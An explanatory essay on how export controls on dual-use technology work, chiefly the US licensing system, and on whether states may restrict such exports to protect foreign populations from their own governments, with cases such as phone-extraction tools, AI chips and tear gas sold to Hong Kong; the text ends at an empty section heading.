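# Restricting exports of dangerous technology to protect people abroad from their own governments

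## How export restrictions work and the reasons states give for them

An export restriction forbids sending goods, software or technical know-how abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. States restrict exports of weapons and also of dual-use technology, which has both ordinary civilian uses and military or repressive ones, such as centrifuges, imaging satellites and fast computer chips. The dual-use category has no clear boundary. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, point out that some security specialists include anything that might have military uses in future, while many scientists and entrepreneurs reject such worries as hypothetical.

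Governments usually defend export restrictions with a security justification, which holds that the restriction protects the restricting state, its allies or world peace. At least in principle, they could also use a protective justification, which holds that a restriction is right chiefly because it protects people abroad from abuse by their rulers. Anyone acting on the protective justification has to work within a system that officials built mostly for security. The American system is a natural example because it reaches further beyond its own borders than most and its rules are public, including the number of days each department has to reply.

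### One application, from exporter to decision

Suppose an American company makes equipment that extracts data from locked phones, and a foreign interior ministry wants to buy it. The company must first find out whether American law covers the product. Dual-use goods fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces. The State Department regulates weapons under separate rules. BIS's Commerce Control List has a code for each kind of item, and according to BIS's *Part 734*, which covers the scope of the regulations, digital forensics tools have their own code. Ordinary goods that aren't on the list still fall under the regulations and are labelled "EAR99", but most can be exported without a licence. The regulations mostly don't cover published software or the results of open research.

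Whether the company needs a licence for a listed item depends partly on the destination, because the regulations sort countries into groups, and the same item may go freely to one country but need permission for another. It also depends on the end use (what the buyer will do with the item) and the end user (who the buyer is). Most licence decisions depend on these two facts. Here the end user is the ministry, which might use the item to investigate murders or to go through the contacts of arrested demonstrators. The order form would look the same in both cases.

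After the company applies, *Part 750*, BIS's chapter on licensing, gives the bureau nine days from registration to check the paperwork and then approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, return it, or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application and have thirty days to recommend an answer. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, and Energy at nuclear goods. State's longer list of concerns includes crime control, so it is the department most likely to ask about the demonstrators. A department that wants a denial must cite a basis in both statute and regulation, and one that doesn't respond within thirty days is treated as having no objection.

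If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a second committee, which votes, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The stages total ninety days, the legal limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. That limit excludes time officials spend checking the buyer's identity and reliability, or seeking an assurance from the buyer's government that the end use is suitable. In the phone case, that assurance would come from the government whose conduct is in doubt.

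An export licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers only the items, end use and parties that the company described in its application. BIS can attach conditions, which the company must pass on to the buyer, and can revoke the licence without notice. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it gives the company its reasons in writing, as far as secrecy allows, along with any changes that might lead it to approve the sale. The company then has twenty days to respond and, after a final denial, forty-five days to appeal.

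Two other instruments influence a licensing decision before anyone reads the application. The first is the review policy BIS sets for each class of case, which may be a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. In January 2026, BIS moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The second is the Entity List, which names end users that need a licence for goods others could buy without one. The departments propose names for the list and vote on them, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile.

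In ordinary years the system filters trade more than it blocks it. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85% of them, in an average of 38 days, as reported in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The average had risen to 62 days in 2025, by the count in a critical letter to the bureau that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted. Since then some exporters have waited more than a year. WXXI-placeholder

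WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) attributes that figure to the head of the US China Business Council, which represents firms that would benefit from faster approvals. It also reports that current and former BIS employees blamed the bureau's head for screening every application himself. A licence that is never issued restricts trade just as a denial does, but without anyone having to give a reason.

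Enforcement happens mostly after the goods have shipped. A law-firm summary, Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, counts 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, 54 of them before shipment. The total is about one check for every twenty applications at the 2023 volume. An inspector can confirm that the phone equipment is in the ministry's building, but it is much harder to find out whose phones have passed through it.

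Penalties range from warning letters to fines, loss of export privileges and criminal prosecution. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* puts total civil and criminal penalties for 2025 at about $324 million, eighteen times the previous year's total. A good part of the rise comes from the $95 million that Cadence Design Systems paid for selling chip-design software and hardware to Chinese parties that were on the Entity List and that BIS linked to China's nuclear weapons programme.

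### Reaching goods made abroad

If the US government refuses the sale, the ministry can try a supplier in another country, but American law may still apply. The regulations cover American goods wherever they are. They also cover a foreign product if controlled American parts or software make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for sales to the few countries under the tightest restrictions. For some sensitive items, any American content is enough.

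The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover products with no American parts. A foreign-made item is subject to American export controls if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. For example, if a Taiwanese factory uses machines that embody the specified American technology to make a chip for a Chinese customer, the sale may need an American licence even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American. Each version of the rule applies only to certain products and certain destinations or end users, so the same chip may go to another customer without an American licence.

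BIS first built the end-user version around the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute, a training firm. In 2022 it extended the method to other Chinese organisations and, within a day of the invasion of Ukraine, to Russia and Belarus. The rule matters most where American firms control a key step in production but make few of the finished goods. The United States manufactures only about a tenth of the world's integrated circuits, as a book review in the magazine Phenomenal World notes, so its chip controls on China rely heavily on this rule. The rule is attractive for protective restrictions because fewer substitutes reach the ruler, but it also lets one state decide what two foreigners may sell each other.

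### Four reasons

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the dual-use system, opens with a statement of policy, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The policy's aims overlap, but most of them fall under four kinds of reason for restricting exports.

Military security comes first in the text. Congress wanted to restrict exports of items that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of the United States, and to preserve American military superiority. Non-proliferation aims to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whoever the buyer is. Unlike military security, it can target friendly states.

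The third reason is economic advantage. In the Act, Congress listed a stronger defence industry among the purposes of control and called American technological leadership a requirement of national security. But the same passage directs officials to assess how much controls damage that leadership, so the economic reason often counts against controls. Officials are also reluctant to admit that it motivates them. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that both the national security adviser and the Treasury secretary had insisted that security, not competitiveness, was the main motive.

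The fourth reason is foreign policy. By statute, one purpose of export controls is to carry out American foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy". The State Department official who worries about the phone equipment can cite this wording. But it also makes human rights one part of foreign policy among others, and an administration that values its relations with the ministry's country may weigh human rights against its other interests there.

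### Which reason drove which arrangement

The United States passed its first peacetime export control law in 1949. *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, treats the law as a product of the Cold War. The book's reviewer in Phenomenal World is not convinced, because the congressional record shows legislators worrying about short supply, foreign policy and national security, largely in that order, and because the dispute that nearly defeated the bill was over edible fats and oils.

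The Cold War purpose is much clearer in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies ran a common embargo on the Soviet bloc. The United States needed its allies because West Germany and others had older and deeper trade with Eastern Europe than it did. The purpose was military security, with economic strength counted as part of it. Gallagher and colleagues describe the aim as maximising the West's military, economic and technological power relative to the communist countries.

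The treatment of China suggests that how communist governments treated their people was not the main reason for the embargo. China remained a one-party state, but in 1983 the Reagan administration, which valued it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, moved it into the most liberal category of control, together with Western Europe and Japan. According to Phenomenal World, the value of approved licences rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985.

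Countries that make sensitive goods formed supplier groups to limit proliferation by agreeing on what to withhold from everyone else. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, began in 1985 after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the nuclear group, so these groups were not divided along lines of free and unfree countries. Non-proliferation can still protect people from their own rulers, but only as a by-product. It would have protected the Kurds of Halabja in 1988 had it kept Iraq from obtaining the gas used against them. Gallagher and colleagues judge that withholding technology in this way has slowed determined governments but rarely stopped them, and has sometimes pushed them to develop it at home.

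The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in the 1990s and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Like CoCom, it was motivated by military security, but its members hope to prevent dangerous build-ups of arms anywhere rather than hold back one bloc. It is voluntary, relies largely on members reporting their sales to each other, and makes decisions by consensus among members that include Russia. CNAS considers it too narrow to deal well with human rights abuses that technology makes possible. Governments have since tried to address that concern in their export restrictions.

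### Could the human-rights reason stand alone?

The 2018 Act leaves some doubt about when officials may restrict exports. Its statement of policy ends by allowing them to use their powers only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" listed. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every restriction. A ban on phone-extraction tools, for example, does nothing for cooperation with NATO forces, which is one of the objectives. The more plausible reading is that officials must consider every objective. Even then, they have to justify the economic cost of a restriction meant to protect human rights, and Congress warned in the same section that controls by one country alone are less effective when buyers can easily find the goods elsewhere.

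Actual export restrictions seldom rest on a single reason. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the targets included both defence and surveillance technologies, according to CNAS. Someone could support that restriction out of concern only for military security or only for the people under surveillance, so it is poor evidence of what either reason could justify by itself.

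The phone equipment is a clearer test. If the interior ministry belongs to a friendly state that threatens none of its neighbours, seeks no forbidden weapons and competes with no American industry, then military security, non-proliferation and economic advantage give no reason to refuse the sale, and foreign policy in the ordinary sense favours it. The only remaining reason to refuse is that the ministry is likely to use the equipment against people who have no say in the purchase, and the question is whether that reason is enough.

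## The protective argument, premise by premise

A ministry's brutality isn't enough of a reason to refuse it the phone equipment. The refusal also has to help the people whose phones the ministry would search, and it has to help them more than it costs them. Written out in full, the protective justification has five premises:

1. The regime would probably use the capability to violate the basic rights of people it rules.
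2. Withholding the capability would prevent or usefully delay much of that harm.
3. What those people lose by the restriction is less than what it spares them.
4. No milder measure would do as well.
5. The restricting state may act for them.

If all five premises are true, the state may withhold the capability even if it gains no security itself. The philosopher Cécile Fabre sets similar conditions in *Economic Statecraft* (2019), where she argues that states may use economic sanctions to enforce human rights if the sanctions are necessary, proportionate and reasonably effective.

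Whether a regime would misuse a capability depends on the capability as well as the regime. A government that tortures prisoners might use flood-forecasting software only to forecast floods. Because the abuse lies in the future, the premise is a matter of probability, and a lower probability may justify acting when the abuse would be graver. Some writers would reject the argument at this point because they model the ethics of sanctions on just war theory, which gives a state no just cause to act against an attack that isn't yet imminent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* reports the reply that there's no clear reason to judge an arms embargo by the rules for starting a war. A pharmacist, for example, can refuse to sell poison to a man who has threatened his wife, even if he isn't about to use it.

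The premise about prevention concerns how much of the expected abuse the refusal would prevent, after accounting for substitutes and smuggling. If the ministry can buy the same equipment elsewhere next month, the refusal would prevent almost none of it. Delay is useful only if something might happen in the meantime, such as the government losing an election or journalists switching to phones that are harder to open.

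The losses in the third premise often fall on different people from the gains. The refusal may spare a dissident from arrest while a murder victim's family waits longer for a trial. Sometimes a restriction hurts the people it should protect. According to the encyclopedia entry, an arms embargo during the break-up of Yugoslavia kept Bosnian Muslims from getting weapons to defend themselves against genocidal attacks. Similarly, according to *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions*, broad sanctions hurt opposition groups and marginalised people most, leave the elite insulated and may encourage repression. This evidence is weaker against refusing a single police tool, which hardly disturbs an economy. Fabre would also count losses to exporters, their workers and third countries, so the premise covers only part of what makes a restriction proportionate.

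The premise about milder measures is too easy to satisfy as worded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ministry would use the equipment to make 200 wrongful arrests a year and would need two years to find a substitute. Refusing the sale would prevent 400 wrongful arrests but leave 30 murders unsolved. If the exporter instead supplied a laboratory under a judge's control, that would prevent 350 of the arrests and leave five murders unsolved. The laboratory would prevent fewer arrests, so strictly speaking no milder measure does as well. But refusing the sale would prevent just 50 more arrests than the laboratory would, while leaving 25 more murders unsolved. The premise makes more sense if the extra protection has to justify the extra harm.

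"Act for them" in the last premise is ambiguous. It could mean acting for their benefit, which people often do for strangers without asking, or acting in their name, which normally takes some kind of authorisation that the ministry's subjects haven't given. How much authorisation a state needs depends partly on how forcefully it restricts the trade.

The argument also shows only that the state *may* refuse, and a further premise about duty is needed to show that it *must*. Fabre thinks people have duties to protect the human rights of others, but only when this requires no more than a moderate sacrifice. If refusing a contract would ruin a region that depends on one factory, a state might therefore be free to refuse or accept it. The duty not to contribute to abuse may be stricter, but it belongs to a different argument.

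### Other reasons for the same refusal

A state could refuse to export the phone equipment for several reasons, which are easy to conflate. In GZERO Media's *The US, China, and chips*, Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official who oversaw export controls, said that China was misusing AI to oppress its population and embolden its army, and that the United States and its allies "should not be complicit in this". Her answer combines three reasons (protecting people in China, security and avoiding complicity), though different facts would defeat each one.

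Self-defence would be a reason to refuse the export if the ministry might extract secrets from the phones of visiting American officials, but not otherwise, however many demonstrators the ministry arrested.

Defence of third countries would apply if the ministry planned to share the equipment with an army that was about to invade a neighbour. As in the protective argument, the refusal would benefit foreigners, but it would protect them from a foreign government rather than their own. The problem of consent is easier in this case because the neighbour's government can ask for help.

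Avoiding complicity is harder to distinguish from protection, because it also starts from what the ministry does to its own people. According to the encyclopedia entry, Noam Zohar argues that a state becomes an accomplice if it lets its citizens sell weapons to a government it suspects will use them to violate human rights. James Christensen has also developed an account of complicity for the arms trade. On such a view, a state refuses a sale to avoid taking part in the abuse, and it succeeds even if the ministry buys identical equipment from a rival supplier the next day. The protective argument fails in that case, because the refusal protects no one.

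Zohar's view also puts the burden of justification on the state that allows the sale, but it has its own problems. Many people would say that an accomplice has to know about the crime or intend it, and that suspicion isn't enough. And since armies can't fight without food, Zohar's reasoning seems to forbid food exports to any government with an abusive army. The protective argument avoids that conclusion because a population that goes hungry loses more than it gains.

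Punishment is a response to what a regime has already done. Someone who only wants to protect people could sell to a regime with a terrible past if it has no harmful use for the item, and could refuse a new government with no record. Leverage means withholding something until the regime changes its behaviour, for example by releasing prisoners. The item can be anything the rulers want, including luxury cars, whereas a protective restriction has to cover the thing that does the damage. Unlike a protective restriction, leverage that works through general hardship also relies on innocent people suffering enough to put pressure on their rulers.

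This difference affects which evidence is relevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a large study in which sanctions achieved their stated objectives in about a third of cases, a figure that other researchers dispute. But if the ministry can't open the phones, the refusal has protected people even though the ministry's policy hasn't changed.

### Removing the security gain

Restrictions usually have more than one reason behind them. A simple way to tell whether protection is the main one is to suppose the restriction brought no security gain, keep everything else the same, and ask whether it would still stand.

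Suppose a country wants a supercomputer that it could use to simulate nuclear warheads, search intercepted messages and forecast the weather. If inspectors could guarantee that no one would ever use it for weapons, banning the sale would still lose the seller a contract and deprive the country of better forecasts. Protection from surveillance alone would then have to outweigh those losses. It might still justify refusing to sell to the security ministry, but no longer justify refusing the weather service.

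The removal test concerns whether a restriction is justified, which is separate from officials' motives. An official who cares only about warheads may sign a rule that would be worth having for the sake of dissidents alone. *Export Control as National Security Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, presents export controls as tools of American hegemony that restrict users rather than harmful uses. The distinction between justification and motive partly answers this criticism. If the criticism is right about motives, there is good reason to distrust official estimates of the harm averted and to expect officials to overlook abuses by friendly governments. But that doesn't show that a particular restriction would fail the test.

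A restriction can also pass the test when security alone would have been enough, and then it is hard to call protection the chief reason. One can check for this by reversing the test, removing the protection and keeping the security gain.

### Declining, forbidding and stopping others

The argument so far has left out the seller. A state that makes the phone equipment in its own factory can decline to sell it. Refusing doesn't interfere with anyone else's bargain, and sellers don't usually owe an explanation to customers they turn away, though the only pharmacy in a town might.

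Forbidding private firms to sell needs more justification, because the state threatens people with fines or prison for a trade that both sides want. Fabre holds that people have a presumptive right to trade with one another, including across borders, but that they can forfeit it. A regime that uses what it buys to violate human rights has no valid complaint if others interfere with its purchases, and a firm that supplies the means may have none either. This argument works well against a company that sells phone-extraction equipment to a ministry it knows to be abusive, but less well against a chip maker whose customer is a university, if the worry is that a few of the chips will end up with the police.

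Stopping other countries' firms needs the most justification, because the restricting state has no ordinary authority over them. Fabre (2016), in *Secondary economic sanctions*, defends even this, and denies that a state always needs multilateral authorisation to do it. But her defence is about stopping grievous violations that are already under way, so it doesn't cover abuse that a regime might commit in ten years' time. Ruys, an international lawyer at Ghent University, notes that foreign governments can also challenge such sanctions in domestic and international tribunals, or pass blocking statutes against them, though with uncertain results.

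The American foreign direct product rule is a somewhat milder case, because the United States can present it as a condition on the use of its own technology. But the owners of a factory in Taiwan may have bought their machines before the condition existed, and may reasonably feel that they had no say in it.

The most forceful restrictions tend to prevent the most harm, because they cut off rival suppliers. A state will often have to choose between refusing to export, which is easy to justify but achieves little, and a restriction that works but interferes with people over whom the state has no authority.

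Whether withholding a technology is coercion or only a failure to provide it depends on who is affected. It plainly coerces the firm once the law threatens a penalty. It doesn't coerce the regime as long as the refusal comes without a demand. For the population, the answer depends on whether the government is withholding its own goods or blocking someone else's. If the American government declines to sell a hospital a scanner, the hospital goes without help. If it stops a Swiss company from delivering a scanner that the hospital has already paid for, that is closer to taking the scanner away. *Ethics of economic sanctions* (2026), a conference paper, similarly argues that whether sanctions kill people or let them die depends on how the enforcers are related to the trading parties.

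Fabre thinks that, other things being equal, wrongfully doing harm is worse than wrongfully allowing it, so a state that isn't sure whether sanctions would do more good than harm should lean towards not imposing them. Barry, who reviewed Fabre's *Economic Statecraft* for *Mind*, isn't convinced that this applies when a state's own firms are trading with the regime. Such a state is not a bystander, because its laws recognise and protect the trade. Barry is thinking mainly of countries that buy natural resources from abusive regimes, but the point seems at least as strong for exports that officials have examined and licensed. If both licensing and refusing an export can contribute to harm, doubt alone is not a reason to prefer either.

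### Batons, databases, messages and chips

How well the argument works depends a great deal on whether an abusive ministry wants to buy electric-shock batons, a police database, encrypted messaging software or general-purpose AI chips.

The batons easily pass the removal test, because nobody's national security depends on them. The European Union already has a law on such goods, and its stated aim is to prevent torture and executions in countries outside the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2025), the law bans trade in goods that have no practical use except abuse, and requires a licence for goods that police might use legitimately. The 2025 update moved gang chains from the licensed group to the banned one, on the grounds that they are inherently degrading and do nothing legitimate that ordinary hand or leg restraints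 can't do. It has been in force since 20 August 2025, according to the British government's Export Control Joint Unit (2025). Omega Research Foundation's *European Union Significantly Strengthens Region-Wide Efforts to End the Torture Trade* calls for the EU to ban direct-contact shock weapons as well.

The public loses very little if its police have no shock batons, and a promise to use them properly gives little assurance when they are used in a cell, out of public view. The argument is weakest on how much harm a ban would prevent, because batons are easy to make and a torturer without one can use a stick. Many people will still feel sure that the sale is wrong, probably more because they think it makes the seller complicit than because they think a ban would protect people.

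The database is more like the phone equipment. Software that links identity, vehicle and travel records can find a kidnapper or everyone who attended a rally. Kanetake, in *The EU's dual-use export control and human rights risks*, describes the controversy after the Arab Spring over European surveillance technology that had allegedly helped autocratic states monitor and arrest dissidents, and notes that digital technology is also indispensable to ordinary life. Refusing the database could avert more harm than refusing batons if the ministry lacks the skill to build its own database. But the software may not be the scarce part. *Export Controls and Human Rights*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 2023 American proposal on outbound investment that aimed to keep capital and know-how, too, from advancing foreign surveillance. A milder measure would be to sell a version that records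 every search for a court to inspect, but this helps only if the court is independent. For a friendly ministry, the restriction passes the removal test if the likely abuse is grave enough to outweigh slower police work.

For encrypted messaging, the protective argument supports export rather than restriction. The secret police could use it to hide their plans, but they probably have secure channels already, while dissidents may have nothing else. Withholding it would take away a means of protection, as the embargo did in Bosnia. It would also prevent little harm, since anyone can download published encryption software. A government might still want to restrict it so that its intelligence services can read foreign messages. Without that security gain, there is no reason to restrict the software, and protecting dissidents is a fairly good reason to give it away.

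AI chips are the hardest of the four because they can do almost anything that needs a lot of computation. Some would probably be used for surveillance and others by hospitals, schools and businesses, so the population could lose a great deal if exports were refused. Advanced chips are much harder to make than batons, so a refusal is more likely to avert harm. But searching camera footage for faces probably takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, so the police might need only a small number that got past the controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume officials can verify use after the sale, detect diversion through other countries and block remote access, but don't give them the means to do so.

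Governments could also consider measures milder than a ban. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses mechanisms built into chips that could verify whether buyers keep to agreed limits on their use, and suggests that many honest buyers would welcome a way to prove that they do. If such mechanisms worked, a complete ban would be harder to defend. But they would have the most trouble with the abuse that matters here, because searching for a protester's face involves the same computation as searching for a murderer's. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay by a supporter of chip controls, raises the option of ending chip sales to China but letting Chinese companies rent computing power remotely, with monitoring for dangerous work. The author admits that China would probably find this condescending.

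Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has argued for chip controls partly because he fears AI-enabled autocracy, and his company also competes with Chinese developers. Governments mix their reasons too. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its October 2022 controls on China in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release that lists weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses as uses of the restricted technology. One official, Thea Kendler, said China was using its computing capabilities both to surveil its own citizens and to modernise its military. But Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau, called protecting national security his "north star".

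The Bureau of Industry and Security's decision in January 2026 to relax its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products hints at which reason weighed most. The preamble to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites national security and American technological superiority, and doesn't mention human rights. Exporters must show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and an independent laboratory must test the chips' performance, which doesn't reveal whom the buyer will use the chips to watch. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's new head, said in its announcement that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

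Officials eased the restriction without claiming that China had begun to treat its citizens better, which suggests that concern for those citizens hadn't kept it in place. The evidence is imperfect, though, because a different administration made this decision.

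## The duty not to supply oppressors and the reply that others will

Refusing to sell phone equipment to an oppressive government's interior ministry protects nobody if a rival firm will sell it the same equipment next week, but many people would still think the sale wrong. In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* (2015), the political philosopher James Christensen defends a similar judgement about the arms trade, a subject he thought his colleagues had virtually ignored.

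### The right that allows the arms trade and limits it

Christensen would keep the arms trade. He starts from a right to security, which is a cluster of rights not to be killed, tortured, raped or assaulted. This right gives every state a duty to protect its citizens, and no state can realistically do that without weapons. Worldwide disarmament wouldn't remove the need for them, because some states could secretly keep their arsenals or rebuild them later. Some states can't make adequate weapons, so a ban on trade would leave their people exposed. Others could make weapons but less efficiently than foreign firms, and Christensen sees no reason why they shouldn't import them. If states may import weapons, some suppliers must be allowed to export them.

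The same right limits what sellers may offer, because nobody may sell a weapon that nobody may use. This would apply to nerve gas, which drifts far from the battlefield, and to landmines, which keep killing people long after a war ends.

A state must protect its own citizens, and it must not deprive anyone anywhere of their security. A government whose police torture prisoners and shoot unarmed protesters breaks the second duty. Christensen argues that a state that arms such a government breaks it too, because it facilitates the crimes and so becomes complicit in them. Complicity is responsibility for someone else's wrong, incurred by knowingly helping with it. He treats the duty as one of justice, which states may enforce, so it covers private arms companies as well as government sales.

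According to Christensen, arms transfers contribute to repression in four ways:

- They give security forces tools with which to coerce, maim and kill.
- They make the government stronger relative to its opponents at home.
- They make it stronger relative to foreign states that might intervene to protect its people.
- They show that other states will cooperate with it however it treats its people, which undercuts anything the seller's diplomats say about human rights.

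Only the first requires the police to use the item on someone. A fighter aircraft can make a regime harder to remove even if it is never used against protesters.

### When the seller's own safety is at stake

Governments usually cite security as a reason to restrict exports, but sometimes use it to justify sales. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States sent more arms to governments that helped it against terrorist groups. Christensen cites an analysis of twenty-five countries with a strategic role in that effort. In 2006 the State Department reported serious, grave or significant abuses by the authorities in more than half of them. Defenders of such sales argue that a state owes its own citizens security and may have to arm an unpleasant ally to provide it.

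Christensen doesn't rely on the quick answer that the duty not to harm foreigners outranks the duty to help citizens. Some people deny that the difference between harming and failing to help matters much, and officials who take on the job of protecting the public and then don't do it may be doing more than failing to help. He raises four other difficulties.

Selling to an oppressive regime may not make the seller's own citizens safer. If a terrorist group is fighting the regime, arming the regime could make the group more hostile to the seller and help it recruit. Even a real gain in safety may be more than the seller owes its citizens. A wealthy mother could make her child slightly safer by hiring a guard to patrol the house, but in a reasonably safe neighbourhood the child has no right to a guard, because the right is to adequate security rather than the greatest possible amount. A government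 that wants to sell must also explain why it can't provide adequate security by acceptable means.

The most serious difficulty is that a state has a duty to protect its citizens only by permissible means. Suppose a man leaves in good time for a friend's wedding but hits an unexpected traffic jam, and can now arrive on time only by speeding through red lights. Christensen thinks the man may not do that, and doesn't wrong his friend by being late, because his duty was only to take a permissible course that would probably get him there on time. Likewise, if arming torturers isn't permissible, a state doesn't fail in its duty to its citizens by refusing.

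The obvious objection is that a wedding is trivial. If there were a dying man in the car, the driver could take some risks that would otherwise be wrong, and preventing a terrorist attack seems more like saving the dying man. Christensen agrees that the driver could take more risks, but points out that the driver must still take reasonable care for other people on the road. Christensen then imagines a mother whose child will die without a heart transplant. If she kills a stranger for his heart, she does no more harm than she prevents, but nobody thinks she may do it. Christensen concludes that, except perhaps in the most extreme circumstances, it is wrong to inflict certain grave harms on innocent people even to spare others the same harms.

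He thinks arming a government like Uzbekistan's falls into this category. Uzbekistan received large quantities of American weapons after 2001, and the State Department's 2006 report described torture there as systematic.

The comparison is inexact because the mother kills the stranger herself and her plan requires his death, while the exporter supplies a police force that then chooses to torture, and would be just as content if the weapons were never used. Someone who thinks this difference is important could treat many arms sales more like the dangerous driving, where a lot depends on the size of the risk. Even then, the risk is probably large enough to rule out sales to a regime that tortures routinely, but it may not be for a ministry that occasionally misuses its equipment.

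Britain has used security to justify continuing some military exports, though the case concerned a war rather than repression at home. In September 2024, it suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because ministers saw a clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war. They exempted parts for the F-35 fighter, which go into a pool of spares that many countries share. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), the Defence Secretary had advised that suspending exports of these parts would disrupt the whole F-35 programme and undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO.

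If that advice was right, it partly answers Christensen's doubts about whether the gain is real and whether there are alternatives, since officials saw no way to withhold the parts from Israel alone, but it doesn't answer the transplant objection. The lower court didn't consider an objection of that kind, and held that such questions of defence and foreign relations are for the government to decide.

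### Tear gas for Hong Kong

In September 2014, the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. The foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought it from the United States. This is the inconsequence argument, that a sale is permissible because another supplier would have made it anyway, so the victims are no worse off. Christensen notes in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) that people also used it to defend arming South Africa under apartheid. The argument amounts to setting the share of harm averted (the fraction of the expected abuse that a refusal would prevent) at zero.

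The reply that others will supply oppressors anyway appeals most to consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. But people who reject consequentialism sometimes reason similarly. In a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a soldier is about to shoot twenty villagers and offers to spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Many non-consequentialists think Jim may do it, partly because that villager will die whatever Jim does. In Victor Tadros's variation, the soldier means to kill only one villager, and will give Jim some jelly beans if Jim does it for him. Shooting would leave the villager no worse off, but it seems clearly wrong.

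Unlike Jim, who has to kill someone to get his jelly beans, an arms exporter makes its money even if rebels destroy the weapons on arrival. Christensen sketches an objection that still applies to the exporter, which is that it treats people's vulnerability to their rulers as an opportunity for gain. The exporter differs in this from a funeral director, who also gains from misfortune but does so by relieving it.

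Most of his replies, however, accept that outcomes are what matter. One is that a sale can be reckless given what the seller knew, even if it made no difference. Suppose everything a seller knows suggests that nobody else is offering the same weapons in the same quantity at the same price. It sells them, and later discovers that a rival was offering them all along. An official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence, and turns out to be lucky, is also open to criticism. Consequentialists who assess how people decide can condemn both the seller and the official, though those who look only at actual results might not condemn either.

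A seller who claims beforehand that a sale will make no difference needs to know more than that another supplier is willing. The seller also needs to know how much that supplier can deliver, when and at what price, and whether its government might revoke the licence. In July 2015, Britain gave a firm an open licence to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. Britain keeps no record of the value of sales under such licences, so it can hardly know that the sales make no difference.

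An extra seller may also lower the price. Suppose a ministry has $1 million for tear gas and its only supplier charges $50 a canister, so it buys 20,000. If a British bid brings the price down to $40, the ministry can buy 25,000, whichever firm wins the contract. If it wants only 20,000, the effect depends on what it does with the savings. Christensen admits a weakness in the argument about price, because lower prices also reduce what oppressive states earn by selling arms.

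Even if others would supply the oppressor, the seller's product may be better than theirs. If a ministry's only other option is a tool that unlocks half as many phones, selling it the better tool clearly makes a difference. This argument is strong for advanced American weapons but weak for tear gas, which many countries make.

A state that sells weapons to oppressors also can't credibly ask others to stop, or penalise them if they don't. Christensen argues in The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified* that governments don't usually treat each other's intentions as fixed, or they would think diplomacy a waste of time. Britain could have urged the United States not to sell tear gas to Hong Kong, instead of using American willingness to sell it as an excuse.

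Some defenders of arms sales go further and claim that it's better for a democracy to make the sale than for Russia or China to, because the democracy gains influence over the buyer, keeps money from its rivals and strengthens its own arms industry. Christensen replies that a state can offer many other things in return for better behaviour, and that weapons are among the least appropriate. He says less about the money. If Russia would otherwise spend the proceeds on arming itself, a consequentialist has to count that in favour of the sale.

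In June 2019, during much larger protests in Hong Kong, Britain stopped issuing licences to export crowd-control equipment there. That autumn the US House of Representatives unanimously passed a similar ban, according to Asia Times. The vote may have been unrelated to Britain's decision, but it suggests that Hammond shouldn't have taken American supply for granted.

The police could still buy from mainland China. Liu, in *Chinese suppliers ready to provide tear gas to Hong Kong*, quotes a dealer who said that "a few trucks from Shenzhen could do". *Hong Kong police confirm purchase tear gas canisters made mainland China* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019) then reported that the police had confirmed buying mainland canisters. Another supplier did step in, though not the one Hammond had named. Persuasion might work on a supplier that shares the seller's worries about repression, but was never likely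 to work on China. The British decision may not have stopped many exports, because there were reportedly no live licences for this equipment at the time.

### Expressed harm

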